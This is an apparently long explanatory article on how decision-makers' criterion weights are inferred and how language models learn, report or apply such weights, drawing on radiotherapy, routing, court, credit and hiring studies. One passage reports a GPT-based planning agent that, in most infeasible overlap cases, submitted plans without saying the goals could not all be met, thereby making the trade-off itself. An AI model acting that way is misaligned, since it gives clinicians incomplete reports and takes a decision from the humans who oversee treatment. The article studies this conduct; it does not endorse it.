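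A larger study, *Models for predicting objective function weights in prostate cancer IMRT*, made that comparison using 315 patients and three prediction methods, which performed about equally well. One of them, logistic regression, improved on the population average by 73% for the bladder weight and 74% for the rectum weight. The resulting plans also came closer to the clinical ones, but the improvement was smaller. For the share of the organ receiving at least 70 Gy, it was 29% for the bladder and 35% for the rectum.

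One likely reason for the difference is the flat maximum that Dawes described, where large changes in the weights barely change the result. Another is that no weights on these few objectives could fully reproduce what the planners did. In that case some of the remaining distance from the clinical plans reflects criteria or habits that the formula leaves out.

Some recovered weights are also poor evidence of what planners care about. Many objectives penalise only the dose above a threshold. If a plan keeps the femoral heads below theirs, the penalty is zero, so if one weight fits the plan, any larger weight does too. The 1% weight may be low only because the hips were easy to protect.

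Weights that change with anatomy are similarly ambiguous. Suppose a planner never lets the rectum get more than 30 Gy and, within that limit, minimises the tumour's shortfall. For the patient in the table, that planner picks Plan C, which implies that 1 Gy of shortfall counts as much as 1.5 to 3 Gy to the rectum. A second patient's frontier has three plans: 31 Gy to the rectum with no shortfall, 30 Gy with a shortfall of 1 Gy, and 29 Gy with a shortfall of 3 Gy. The planner picks the middle one, which implies that 1 Gy of shortfall counts as much as 0.5 to 1 Gy to the rectum. The two ranges do not overlap, so an analyst would conclude that the planner's priorities had changed, even though the planner followed the same non-compensatory rule both times. A model that predicts weights from anatomy might still imitate this planner well, but it would go wrong if the hospital changed the limit to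 28 Gy, because the model does not include the limit.

### Whether doctors accept the trade-offs

Many newer systems learn to predict the dose distribution that planners would produce and then look for a plan that delivers it. Some of them still use inverse optimisation. *Gamma knife knowledge-based planning with isocenter selection*, for example, uses it to work out weights from a predicted dose instead of a finished plan. Doctors have to judge whether the resulting balance is acceptable, and several recent studies asked them to do so.

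The most realistic of these took place in Heidelberg and is reported in *Prospective blinded clinical evaluation of a fully automated workflow for prostate radiotherapy* (Neugebauer, Bolten and colleagues, 2026). Staff planned treatment for 22 consecutive patients as usual, while an automated system outlined the organs and target and made its own plan for each patient. Oncologists who didn't know which plan was which then rated both and chose one for treatment. They found 19 of the 22 automated plans (86%) and 21 of the staff's (95%) acceptable. They chose the staff's plan 11 times and the automated plan 4 times, considered the two equivalent 6 times, and rejected both once.

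Oncologists rated target coverage "good" in all the automated plans and 86% of the staff's, but they rated rectal sparing "good" in 73% of the automated plans and 91% of the staff's. The automated system also drew smaller targets, with a median of 54 cubic centimetres compared with 68, and this was the main reason doctors preferred the staff's plans. A smaller target should make the rectum easier to spare, so the lower ratings suggest that the planning model gave the rectum less weight than the Heidelberg staff did. This may be because the hospital did not train the model on its own plans. The model came from a software company with its training data already fixed, though the hospital could adjust some settings.

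All three unacceptable automated plans were for patients whose automatically drawn target overlapped a nearby organ, so covering the target conflicted with the organ's dose limit. Neugebauer and colleagues say the planning model was not adapted to such anatomy. The doctors also rejected the staff's plan for one of these patients, so that case may have been difficult for anyone to plan.

Results are better when staff draw the target. In *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, three reviewers each assessed an automated and a manual plan for 20 patients, both based on manual outlines. They would have approved the automated plan in 58 of 60 reviews and the manual plan in 55, and they rated the automated plan better in 45. The rating scale is hard to interpret, because reviewers called the manual plan "unacceptable" in 12 reviews but declined to approve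 it in only 5.

Doctors also disagree about which balance is better. In *Evaluation of deep learning-based automated radiotherapy planning for early-stage lung cancer*, two oncologists chose between a manual and an automated plan in 16 cases. Both considered every automated plan usable. One preferred the automated plan in ten cases and called one a tie, while the other preferred it in six. They gave the same answer in 11 of the 16 cases (69%), so a system that perfectly predicted one oncologist's preferences would match the other's in only those 11.

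High approval in a study may not last in routine use. In the published debate *Parallel/Opposed*, Joseph Harms argues against designing planning systems to minimise human intervention. He cites several prospective studies in which doctors' preference for AI plans fell by several percentage points between pre-clinical testing and adoption. Some clinics keep planners involved. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* reports that all 78 plans were clinically acceptable after planners adjusted them by hand. The adjustments increased the share of patients whose plans met every goal, but the average reduction in predicted side effects was probably too small to matter clinically.

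### Language models as planners

Language models can now operate the planning software themselves, changing the objectives, reading the resulting doses and trying again. Evaluations have mostly compared doses, which can hide a difference in priorities. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, gave GPT-4.1 the goals for 20 patients with head and neck cancer and general guidance on the software, but no past plans. The average dose to most organs was similar to or lower than in the clinical plans. For the left parotid, a salivary gland, the median dose averaged 19 Gy in the model's plans and 23 Gy in the human planners' plans.

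The standard deviation between patients was 3 Gy for the model and 11 Gy for the planners. When a parotid overlapped heavily with the target, doctors sometimes asked planners only to "minimize" its dose, and planners then concentrated on organs they had a better chance of sparing. The model's plans were still designed to spare the parotid in every patient. Yang and colleagues present this as more consistent sparing, and it may be better care. But the model reproduces the planners' decisions less accurately than the averages suggest, because the planners varied the parotid's importance by patient. No clinician rated the plans, so it is unclear which approach doctors would prefer.

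Written reasoning does little to identify a model's weights either. In *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning using a human-in-the-loop reasoning large language model agent*, Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues (2025) tested a planning agent called SAGE on 41 patients with brain metastases. A version built on a reasoning model produced doses comparable to those in the clinical plans. It also produced 609 instances of "trade-off deliberation", compared with 7 for a version without extended reasoning. The researchers found these mainly by searching for words such as "balance" and "versus", so the count is evidence that the model discussed trade-offs, but not of how it settled them. One physicist reviewed the plans and accepted those that met the numerical criteria.

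Training on planners' choices seems to help models make these trade-offs. Wang, Xiao and Chang (2026), in *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy*, found that a Qwen3-14B model without such training often made changes that were too aggressive or had little effect. When asked to spare four organs while keeping the target covered, it raised the weight on each organ to 2.0, regardless of the trade-offs shown in earlier plans for the same patient. The researchers then trained it on 42 examples, hand-corrected to match how human planners work. Given the same request, the trained model compared the earlier plans, in which heavily sparing the optic nerve had reduced target coverage too much, and tightened the optic nerve limit only part of the way. In tests, it improved the requested objectives with less harm to the others. The tests covered only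 eight plans, which the researchers judged by their calculated doses.

Sometimes no plan can meet every goal, and a person has to decide which to give up. *OpenGray* (Nusrat and Thind, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes such cases. Suppose the target and the jawbone share 100 voxels (small cubes of tissue), and each must get either too little dose for the target or too much for the bone. If the goals tolerate 30 underdosed target voxels and 40 overdosed bone voxels, at least 30 voxels will exceed the limits, and the system should refer the case to a human.

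An agent that used GPT-5.6 Terra for every planning step made the correct decision 92% of the time overall but referred only 25% of these overlap cases. A simple arithmetic check using the same case summary caught nine out of ten. Overlap cases made up only 9% of the overall score, so it hid the weakness. When the agent missed one, it submitted a plan and listed the unmet goals without saying that they were impossible to meet together, so in effect it made the trade-off itself. This was partly due to its instructions, under which it could call a request infeasible only after demonstrating the conflict and otherwise had to plan and report what it had missed.

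### Delivery drivers

The same mathematics applies to choosing a route. In the 2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, run by Amazon and MIT, entrants tried to predict the order in which experienced drivers would make their deliveries. Drivers often depart from the shortest route because they know where parking is easy or traffic is bad. Entrants got 6,112 past routes from five American cities, and their models were scored on 3,072 others. The organisers multiplied a measure of how far the predicted order deviated from the driver's by the average travel-time penalty for each correction needed, so a perfect match scored zero.

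Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues applied inverse optimisation to this data after the contest ended (*Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, 2023). They assumed that drivers minimise the total cost of moving between Amazon's delivery zones, and solved for the cost of each move. A general version scored 0.0535, which would have placed 11th among the 48 finalists. They then switched to an algorithm designed for routing and added penalties for breaking three patterns they had noticed in the order of Amazon's zone codes, such as finishing one area before starting the next. That version scored 0.0302, which would have placed second.

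The score was low even though about 32% of zones were in the wrong position. Those zones were usually close to their correct positions, and the score penalizes small errors lightly.

It is also uncertain how much of the result reflects drivers' judgment. *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021), which describes the winning entry, notes that Amazon gives drivers a computed route, which they then adjust. The overall order of zones probably comes largely from Amazon's software, and the local changes from drivers. Amazon did not release the computed routes, so entrants could not check how well the unchanged routes would score. Without that baseline, second place is weak evidence that a model learned what drivers know.

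*A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) uses an example from the same data to show that matching drivers' choices is different from finding a low-cost route. To weigh the two, a company would need to know what drivers gain from their detours, which it can't learn from the recovered costs. A high cost between two zones might be due to bad parking, slow traffic or the layout of Amazon's codes. For zones missing from the training data, the model uses straight-line distance instead.

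## Language models trained on choices made with known weights

Nobody knows the true weights that a radiotherapy planner or a delivery driver gives to different criteria, so researchers can't check whether the weights they recover are right. One way around this is to invent the decision-makers. In 2025 researchers trained two language models on the choices of 100 invented characters, whose weights they had drawn at random. The models learned from 50 examples per character to use several criteria, not just the strongest one. It is less certain how accurately they learned the relative sizes of the weights.

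### A hundred invented shoppers

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by training them further on choices made by characters such as Macbeth and Thor. Each character chose between two products of one kind, such as condos for Macbeth and refrigerators for Thor. A character's options always differed on the same five attributes. Each attribute had a weight between −100 and 100, which was negative if the character disliked the attribute, and the character always chose the option with the higher weighted sum. The training data contained 5,000 of these choices but not the weights.

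The specifications below come from one of the prompts, which asks the model to imagine it is Jason Bourne choosing between two central vacuum systems. The weights are made up for illustration, as are the ranges used to put the attributes on a common scale (700 air watts, 20 decibels, 5 gallons, 40 feet and 10 percentage points).

| Attribute | System A | System B | A minus B, as a share of the range | Weight | Contribution |
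|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction (air watts) | 597 | 926 | −0.47 | 50 | −23.5 |
| Noise (decibels) | 68 | 65 | 0.15 | −70 | −10.5 |
| Dirt capacity (gallons) | 5 | 3 | 0.40 | −20 | −8.0 |
| Hose reach (feet) | 45 | 31 | 0.35 | 90 | 31.5 |
| Filtration (%) | 97 | 95 | 0.20 | 60 | 12.0 |

The contributions add up to 1.5, so Bourne narrowly prefers System A. If System B's hose reached 35 feet instead of 31, A's advantage on reach would shrink to 22.5 and Bourne would prefer B by 7.5.

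A model imitating Bourne would choose A both times if it used only hose reach, and B both times if it counted each attribute for or against an option as Bourne does but gave them all equal weight. It needs roughly the right weights to switch when Bourne does.

Choices like these expose collapse much better than field records, where the attributes often favour the same option. If the five attributes vary independently, they all favour the same option in only one choice in 16 and conflict in the rest.

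### What the models learned

Plunkett and colleagues asked each trained model to make 50 new choices per character and fitted a logistic regression to those choices. The correlation between the fitted and true weights was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

A copy that used only each character's strongest attribute would have scored about 0.65, so the models were using more than one attribute. But a copy with the correct direction for each preference and equal weights would have scored 0.87, because that is the correlation between a number drawn uniformly from −100 to 100 and its sign. Fifty choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, which lowers the models' scores but would also lower the equal-weight copy's score, so the models probably did learn something about the sizes of the weights. Correlating the weights' absolute values would show how much.

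Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of models that anyone can download. They left the original models unchanged and trained small add-on components called LoRA adapters. Models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters all reached a correlation of about 0.9 between fitted and true weights. However, these figures average a separate correlation for each character, and a copy that weighted all criteria equally would score just under 0.9 by that measure. The figures are therefore weak evidence that size made little difference to learning the choices.

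### Asking the model for its weights

A hospital using such a model would want to know its weights without running hundreds of test cases. Plunkett and colleagues gave the trained models the same kinds of choices in fresh conversations and asked them to report how heavily they weighted each attribute, without stating a decision. The reported weights correlated with the fitted ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common-sense guesses about a character's preferences, such as what Macbeth might want in a condo, do not explain the result.

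The researchers then trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. This is a clear improvement, but if the weights were evenly spread, reports that got the direction of every weight right and picked its size at random would also score about 0.75. Even after this training, the models may have been reporting little more than what each character liked and disliked.

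The training also improved reports about 100 characters the models had never been trained to imitate, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The weights for these characters were the models' own assumptions, so common sense could have produced both the choices and the reports. The first experiment had ruled out that explanation by using random weights.

In Qwen3, accurate reports arrived much later than accurate choices:

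| Qwen3-32B | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights against true weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reported weights against fitted weights | 0.25 | 0.83 |

At 32 choices per step, these points correspond to roughly 320 and 960 choices per character. The training data contained no correct reports. Atkinson and colleagues had tried 15 training set-ups and kept the one with the best combined score for choices and reports, so 0.83 is a favourable case. In the runs comparing model sizes, only the 32B model showed signs of learning to report the new weights. The 4B and 8B models ended up with negative correlations, which the researchers could not explain. When they repeated the test on Google's Gemma-4 models, some 31B runs gave accurate reports, but reporting improved at the same time as choosing. The other runs that learned to choose well reported their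 weights poorly, with correlations of 0.3 or less.

The delay seems to depend on where in the network the preferences are stored. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and in the later, more accurate Qwen3 model the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this makes them available to whatever the model already uses to put information into words. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of a 14B model's 40 layers. The model reported the weights behind its choices markedly better than when they trained every layer.

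They also measured how much the same parts of the adapter drove both the choices and the reports. The overlap averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that did not. Individual models varied so much that a low overlap is little help in judging whether a particular model's reports are accurate.

Other kinds of self-description may be harder to improve. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), fine-tuning barely changed how well models described their general dispositions. Scores rose from 0.18 to 0.19 for a Llama model and from 0.13 to 0.20 for a Qwen model. On another test, the self-reports became more accurate, but so did a prediction based on the average behaviour of other models. Fine-tuning had made the model more typical, so a generic description fitted it better.

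### How well people know their own weights

The rheumatologists whose stated weights predicted their judgments badly were not unusual. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) reviews about two decades of similar studies. Slovic and Lichtenstein noted in 1971 that people tend to overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate that of a few major ones. In one study Harries describes, 98% of participants said they had used all four cues, but only 26% had.

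Reilly and Doherty (1989) asked 40 students to judge jobs described by 19 cues. The students' ratings of each cue's importance correlated with their fitted weights at only 0.20 on average when they rated the cues before the task, and 0.44 when they rated them afterwards. These figures aren't directly comparable with the language models' 0.54 and 0.50, because the students rated only importance, while the models' scores also include credit for getting the direction of each weight right. Direction is easy for a student who knows that higher pay is better. If scored only on the sizes of the weights, the models might well do worse than the students.

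People can sometimes recognise a policy that they can't state. Reilly and Doherty found that students picked their own fitted weights out of a set much more often than chance. Harries tried this with general practitioners about ten months after they had made a series of prescribing decisions. Each doctor had three guesses among 12 bar charts, which gives a 25% probability of success by chance. For cholesterol-lowering drugs, 17 of 30 doctors found their fitted policy and 18 of 30 found the policy they had stated. For migraine drugs, 12 of 30 found their fitted policy and 12 of 30 found their stated one. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, which appears to cover the same experiments, also reports no advantage for the stated policies.

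Recognition is weaker evidence of insight than it seems, because a doctor may pick the chart closest to what a doctor ought to do. Doctors who recognized their own chart were not significantly better at stating their weights. In a separate task, Harries let doctors choose which facts to see, and their stated weights were closer to what they looked at than to what affected their decisions. That would explain why doctors give minor cues too much credit.

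Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* that earlier studies of such choices underestimated people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone adds up all the attributes. They fitted several possible rules to each participant's choices and found that only 40% of people used a weighted sum of all the attributes. Reported and fitted weights then correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of choosing a home to rent, and at 0.57 for choosing a film. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Participants also described their own choices better than observers who had seen all of those choices.

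The participants were members of the public expressing personal tastes, and each had just made 100 choices. A charge nurse describing years of practice has a harder task, so the older studies of doctors are probably a better guide to what staff can tell a model's designer.

### What the invented shoppers leave out

The characters never made a mistake. Fifty examples would give much less precise estimates of the weights if the decisions were as inconsistent as the magistrates'. The characters also followed exactly the kind of rule that the regression assumes, and Morris and colleagues' results suggest that many people do not.

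Every choice listed the same five attributes, so the models did not have to identify the relevant attributes or handle unrecorded cues. Each character shopped for a different product, so the models also never had to distinguish between two people who weigh the same case differently. Seven charge nurses created that problem for a single scheduling model.

No expert took part, either. The random weights made a character as likely to dislike high ceilings as to like them, so the models could not guess its preferences. Real staff have more sensible priorities, and a model will start with assumptions about what those are. These assumptions could help it learn a hospital's policy, or make it less accurate where the hospital differs from the norm. Plunkett and colleagues suspect that common-sense assumptions of this kind caused their models' departures from the true weights.

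### When examples help a model that can reason

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered each choice with a single letter. Many current models can write out their reasoning first, which changes how much training examples help. Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, using a 27-billion-parameter Korean model built for company assistants. The model reads a written policy and a customer's request, then picks one of seven actions, such as answering, looking something up with a software tool, asking for confirmation, passing the case to a person or refusing.

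Reasoning made no detectable difference to the model's accuracy on policies like those in its training data. The model was right in 93.5% of 2,800 cases when it reasoned and 94.1% when it answered immediately.

For unfamiliar policies, the researchers wrote a program that determines the correct action, so they knew the true rule, as Plunkett and colleagues did. This rule was non-compensatory because the program checks conditions in a fixed order and acts on the first that holds. On 300 such cases, the model was right 70.7% of the time without reasoning and 88.0% with it.

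Some of the cases came in pairs that differed in one fact. In one pair, a customer asks how an insurance claim is progressing. The assistant should look up the claim's status if the notes don't give it, and answer directly if they do. The model got both cases right in 37% of pairs without reasoning and 80% with it. There were only 30 pairs, so both figures are rough.

Han and colleagues then asked whether better examples could replace the reasoning. They trained some copies of the model further on contrasting pairs for three of the distinctions in the policies, and other copies on the same amount of randomly chosen material. Without reasoning, the targeted examples raised accuracy by 17.5 percentage points on whether to answer or look something up, and by 20 points on whether to act or ask for confirmation first. They raised it by only 2 points on the third distinction, recognising missing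 information, perhaps because the copies trained on random material were already right 80% of the time. Accuracy also rose by 4 points on whether to refuse or pass the case to a person, which the extra examples did not cover, but that gain could easily be due to chance.

A further comparison, which used a different way of reading off the model's decisions, tested both kinds of copy with and without reasoning:

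| Extra training examples | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.1% | 88.7% |
| Targeted | 75.2% | 86.9% |

Once the model could reason, the targeted examples no longer helped. Han and colleagues call examples and reasoning partial substitutes, though the pattern was less certain when they reworded the same scenarios. The targeted examples called for a tool in 38% of cases, compared with 11% for the random ones, so part of their benefit may have come from making the model more likely to use tools in general.

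These results apply to written rules, where the model could work out the right action from the policy in its prompt. The prompt doesn't contain a character's weights, or those of a planner who has never put them into words, so a model has to learn them from examples. The Qwen3 experiment is consistent with this. When Atkinson and colleagues let the fully trained 32B model reason before choosing, its choices matched the true weights about as well as they did without reasoning.

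## A court, a bank and a hiring platform: the weights language models use without training

Many organisations use a language model without training it on their own past decisions. The weight it gives each criterion can then come only from its general training and the prompt. When researchers compared such weights with those of the European Court of Human Rights, some models' weights were close to the court's and others had nothing in common with them. Models did much worse in a similar test on bank loans, but that test compared them with borrowers' repayments instead of the bank's decisions. On a freelance hiring platform, a model balanced several criteria, but nobody has measured whether recruiters balance them the same way.

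### Comparing two lists of weights

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, treat an institution and a language model as two judges of the same cases. They fit a logistic regression to the institution's past decisions and another, with the same cues, to the model's decisions. Each regression produces a list of weights in standard units. The researchers then calculate the *cosine similarity* of the two lists:

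similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_k·b_k) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + … + a_k²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + … + b_k²))

The a's are the institution's weights and the b's are the model's. Similarity is 1 when the two lists are in the same proportions, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when the proportions match but every sign is reversed.

Suppose a bank gives savings a weight of 3, steady employment 2 and a short loan 1. A model that gives each of them a weight of 1 scores 6 / (√14 × √3), or 0.93. Other models would score as follows:

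| Model's weights on savings, employment and short loan | Similarity to the bank |
|---|---|
| 6, 4, 2 (same proportions) | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1 (all equal) | 0.93 |
| 3, 0, 0 (savings only) | 0.80 |
| 1, 2, 3 (order reversed) | 0.71 |
| 3, −2, −1 (two signs wrong) | 0.29 |

The model that uses only savings still has a similarity score of 0.80. With few cues, a high similarity score therefore does not rule out collapse to one criterion, so the individual weights need checking too.

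Cosine similarity does have an advantage over the lens model's matching index, G, because correlated cues don't raise it. In the waiting-list example, the model that ignored one criterion had a G of 0.97 when the criteria correlated at 0.8, but its cosine similarity would be 0.83.

Standard units also shrink the weights of rare facts. A fact that appears in 2% of cases gets about 28% of the weight of an equally influential fact that appears in half of them. A model could therefore miss a rare fact that always settles the case and still score well.

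### The European Court of Human Rights

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial. Weller and Barkett took 1,000 Article 6 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The court had found a violation in half of them. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case on 45 yes-or-no cues in nine families, including delay, access to a lawyer and the integrity of the tribunal. Ten language models then decided the cases with no guidance on how the court weighs the cues.

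Similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini may have had some advantage from coding the cues itself, but the next two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4, scored almost as high without that help. Mistral Large, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were near zero. Neither price nor general benchmark scores predicted which models would do well, so an organisation would have to test models on its own cases.

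A similarity above 0.8 means more with 45 cues than with three. If the nine families were equally important, a model that matched the court perfectly on one family and ignored the others would score only 0.33. The three leading models must have used a wide range of facts. As with the invented shoppers, though, the score doesn't establish that their weights matched the court's in more than direction. If the court's weights follow a bell curve, a model that gave every cue the right direction and the same size of weight would score about 0.80.

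The regression fitted to the court's own decisions had an AUC of 0.714, so given one case with a violation and one without, it ranks the violation higher 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The fitted weights therefore miss much of what determined the court's decisions, perhaps because it lies in combinations of facts or in details that the codes leave out. A language model could match the weights exactly and still reproduce that part of the court's policy badly.

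Across the ten models and three versions of the prompt, similarity correlated at 0.85 with accuracy, meaning agreement with the court's decisions. The lens equation predicts such a correlation, so the result helps check the method but is not independent evidence that the models reasoned like the court.

### Putting the weights in the prompt

The second version of the prompt described the court's fitted weights in words, calling each cue a strong, moderate or weak indicator. Eight of the ten models moved closer to the court, and the gain was statistically significant for three of them (the first three rows below).

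| Model | Similarity without guidance | Similarity with the court's weights in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.21 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.06 | 0.63 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.84 | 0.89 |

A model that starts with the wrong weights can therefore adopt much better ones from a written description. But the description came from a regression on the court's decisions, not from asking the judges. If an organisation asked its staff to describe their weights for the prompt, they might describe them poorly, as the rheumatologists would have done.

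In the third version, the researchers told each model how its own weights had differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved about as much as before, reaching 0.70. Grok 4.1 Fast fell from 0.84 to 0.50, so such feedback can worsen a policy that was already close to the court's.

### The bank's records

For their second study, Weller and Barkett used the German Credit data, 1,000 loans from a bank in southern Germany with 20 facts about each loan and borrower. Each loan is labeled "good" or "bad". They compared five models on 600 of the loans, half good and half bad.

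Similarity was low, ranging from −0.25 to 0.06, and no model got above 0.21 with the fitted weights in its prompt. Without guidance, the models classified 44% to 54% of the loans correctly, compared with 71.5% for the regression. Weller and Barkett treat the labels as the bank's past decisions, so they conclude that the models' policies were far from the bank's.

The labels record whether each borrower complied with the credit contract, according to the documentation in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data based on work by Grömping. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, adds that the bank had judged all these applicants creditworthy and given them loans. The labels therefore don't record the credit officers' decisions, which were the same in all 1,000 cases, so no regression can recover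 the officers' weights from them.

In lens-model terms, the study compared the models with repayment outcomes rather than with the staff's judgments. The 71.5% measures how well the recorded facts predict repayment, and the 44% to 54% measures how well the models predicted it. The models predicted repayment poorly on this sample, but their judgments might have been close to those of the bank's officers or far from them. The officers may also have had aims that a repayment label leaves out, such as keeping a long-standing customer.

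The way the officers chose borrowers could also have distorted the relationships in the data. Suppose they lent to people with few savings only when something else reassured them, such as a good impression at the interview. Borrowers with few savings would then repay about as often as the rest, and the regression would give savings little weight. A model that treated low savings as a warning could be wrong about the borrowers in the data even if it was right about applicants in general.

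### A mislabelled file

The wording of the data may also have lowered the similarity. Weller and Barkett cite a 1994 version of the file, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository says has "severe errors" in its coding information. As *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* explains, the code for foreign workers is reversed, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appear to be German. The code for sex and marital status is also wrong, because one value covers single men as well as women who are or have been married, although the old documentation assigns it only to women. The borrowers' sex therefore cannot be recovered.

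Reversing a label does not affect how well a regression fits, because the regression uses only numbers, but a language model also uses the meaning of the words. If Weller and Barkett gave the models the old descriptions, those descriptions would have wrongly identified almost every applicant as a foreign worker and many single men as women. Common-sense inferences from these errors would then have misled the models.

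Each model followed its own steady policy, since a regression on the 20 facts could predict its decisions with an AUC of 0.91 or more. The policies differed greatly in strictness, which cosine similarity does not measure. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of the applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%.

Strictness also makes the accuracy figures misleading. If 300 of 600 applicants would repay, a lender that approves only 33 can't be right more than 55.5% of the time. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 33 and was right 52.5% of the time, which implies that 24 of those 33 repaid their loans. It could therefore pick out some reliable borrowers, even though its overall accuracy was close to chance. GPT-5.4-nano could not. It approved 303 applicants, of whom only 134 repaid, and its accuracy of 44% was lower than random guessing would be expected to achieve.

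### Should a model copy discriminatory weights?

The regression on repayment gave noticeable weight to two attributes that anti-discrimination law now protects. With the weight vector scaled to length 1, the combined attribute for sex and marital status had a weight of 0.16 and foreign-worker status had 0.13, about as much as employment or housing. The models gave both somewhat less weight, averaging 0.08 and 0.11.

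When the prompt described the fitted weights, the models gave more weight to ordinary financial facts. The average weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, on the length of the loan from 0.06 to 0.18, and on its amount from 0.08 to 0.16. The weight on sex and marital status barely changed. The weight on foreign-worker status fell in four of the five models. In Claude Haiku 4.5 it fell from 0.15 to 0.03, even though Claude described this status as highly important in 56.8% of cases.

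Weller and Barkett suggest that the models resist using protected attributes, perhaps because of their safety training. They acknowledge that the models may instead be bad at adopting an arbitrary policy. Resistance seems the likelier explanation, since the same prompt did shift the weights on financial facts. Whatever the cause, a model that behaves this way will copy a lender's trade-offs less faithfully, though it may make better lending decisions.

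Weller and Barkett suggest using similarity to measure how far a model still has to move toward an institution's policy when that policy is legitimate. If the policy may be discriminatory, they suggest using the weights to audit what the model relies on, without treating a high score as a goal. A single similarity score mixes the two purposes. It would make more sense to score the legitimate criteria for their match with staff, and separately check that the protected attributes have little or no effect.

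The weight an officer's decisions give to a protected attribute may reflect prejudice. A weight derived from repayment records reflects a statistical difference between groups, which may itself come from unequal access to work or housing. Lending law can forbid a bank to use an attribute even when it predicts repayment, so accuracy alone does not justify copying the weight.

An attribute deleted from the records can still affect the fitted weights when other cues correlate with it. Suppose loan officers give job tenure a weight of 1 and being a citizen a weight of 0.5, in standard units, and the two correlate at 0.4. A regression without citizenship gives tenure a weight of 1 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 1.2. The extra 0.2 comes from the officers' preference for citizens. A designer can keep tenure's weight at 1 by including citizenship when fitting the weights and then treating every applicant as having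 the same status when using them. Someone still has to decide whether tenure is a fair criterion for people who arrived in the country recently.

### A hiring platform

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of correlated cues by inventing the candidates. They work at Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, and studied Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model the platform was using. They used a *factorial design*, which combines every value of one attribute with every value of the others. This makes the attributes independent, so the weight measured for experience doesn't include the effect of price or education.

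The researchers created 10,800 profiles of software developers and 16 project descriptions. The profiles differed in skills, experience, price, reputation on the platform and other attributes, including names that suggested the person's sex and ethnic origin. Gemini scored all 172,800 pairings from 0 to 10 for the probability of hiring, and the researchers fitted a weighted sum to the scores. The largest effects of each attribute, compared with a candidate who matched the project well, were as follows:

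| Change from the well-matched candidate | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| One year of experience when the project asks for five | −2.25 |
| No past projects or ratings on the platform | −1.2 |
| Skills far from those required | −0.7 |
| Daily rate different from the client's | up to −0.6 |
| Wants remote work when the project is on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female or Arabic-sounding name | about 0 |

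The weighted sum explained 90% of the variance in the scores. That alone is not evidence against collapse onto a single criterion, because a weighted sum would also fit very well if the model scored candidates on experience alone. The profiles had one, five or nine years of experience in equal numbers, and the published effects imply that experience produced about 69% of the variance. The other criteria produced about another 21%. The model was therefore using several criteria, because a factorial design varies them independently and experience can't account for that 21%.

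The model also traded the criteria against each other. A freelancer whose only weakness is having just one year of experience loses 2.25 points and ranks below one with enough experience but distant skills and no reputation, who loses 1.9. If the second freelancer's daily rate also incurs the full 0.6 penalty, the total loss is 2.5 and the order reverses. The weights don't meet Karelaia and Hogarth's test for a non-compensatory rule, because the penalties for the other weaknesses add up to more than 2.25.

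The 69% depends on the researchers' choice to give a third of the profiles too little experience. Experience would matter much less on a typical shortlist. The model scored candidates with nine years of experience only 0.07 points higher than those with five, so among candidates who meet the requirement, reputation, skills, price and location would determine the order.

### The missing recruiters

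Hoffmann and colleagues tested no recruiters, so their study can't show whether Gemini weighs the criteria correctly. Gemini penalised freelancers who charged less than the client had offered, apparently because it treated a low rate as a sign of inexperience. Some recruiters might do the same, while others would be glad to save the money. Recruiters might also reject anyone with one year of experience whatever their other strengths, in which case Gemini would be wrong to let those strengths compensate.

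The researchers propose giving recruiters the same profiles and telling them that their ratings will determine which real freelancers the platform recommends to them. That gives recruiters a reason to answer honestly. It might also reduce the gap between decisions on paper and decisions in practice that appeared among the San Diego judges.

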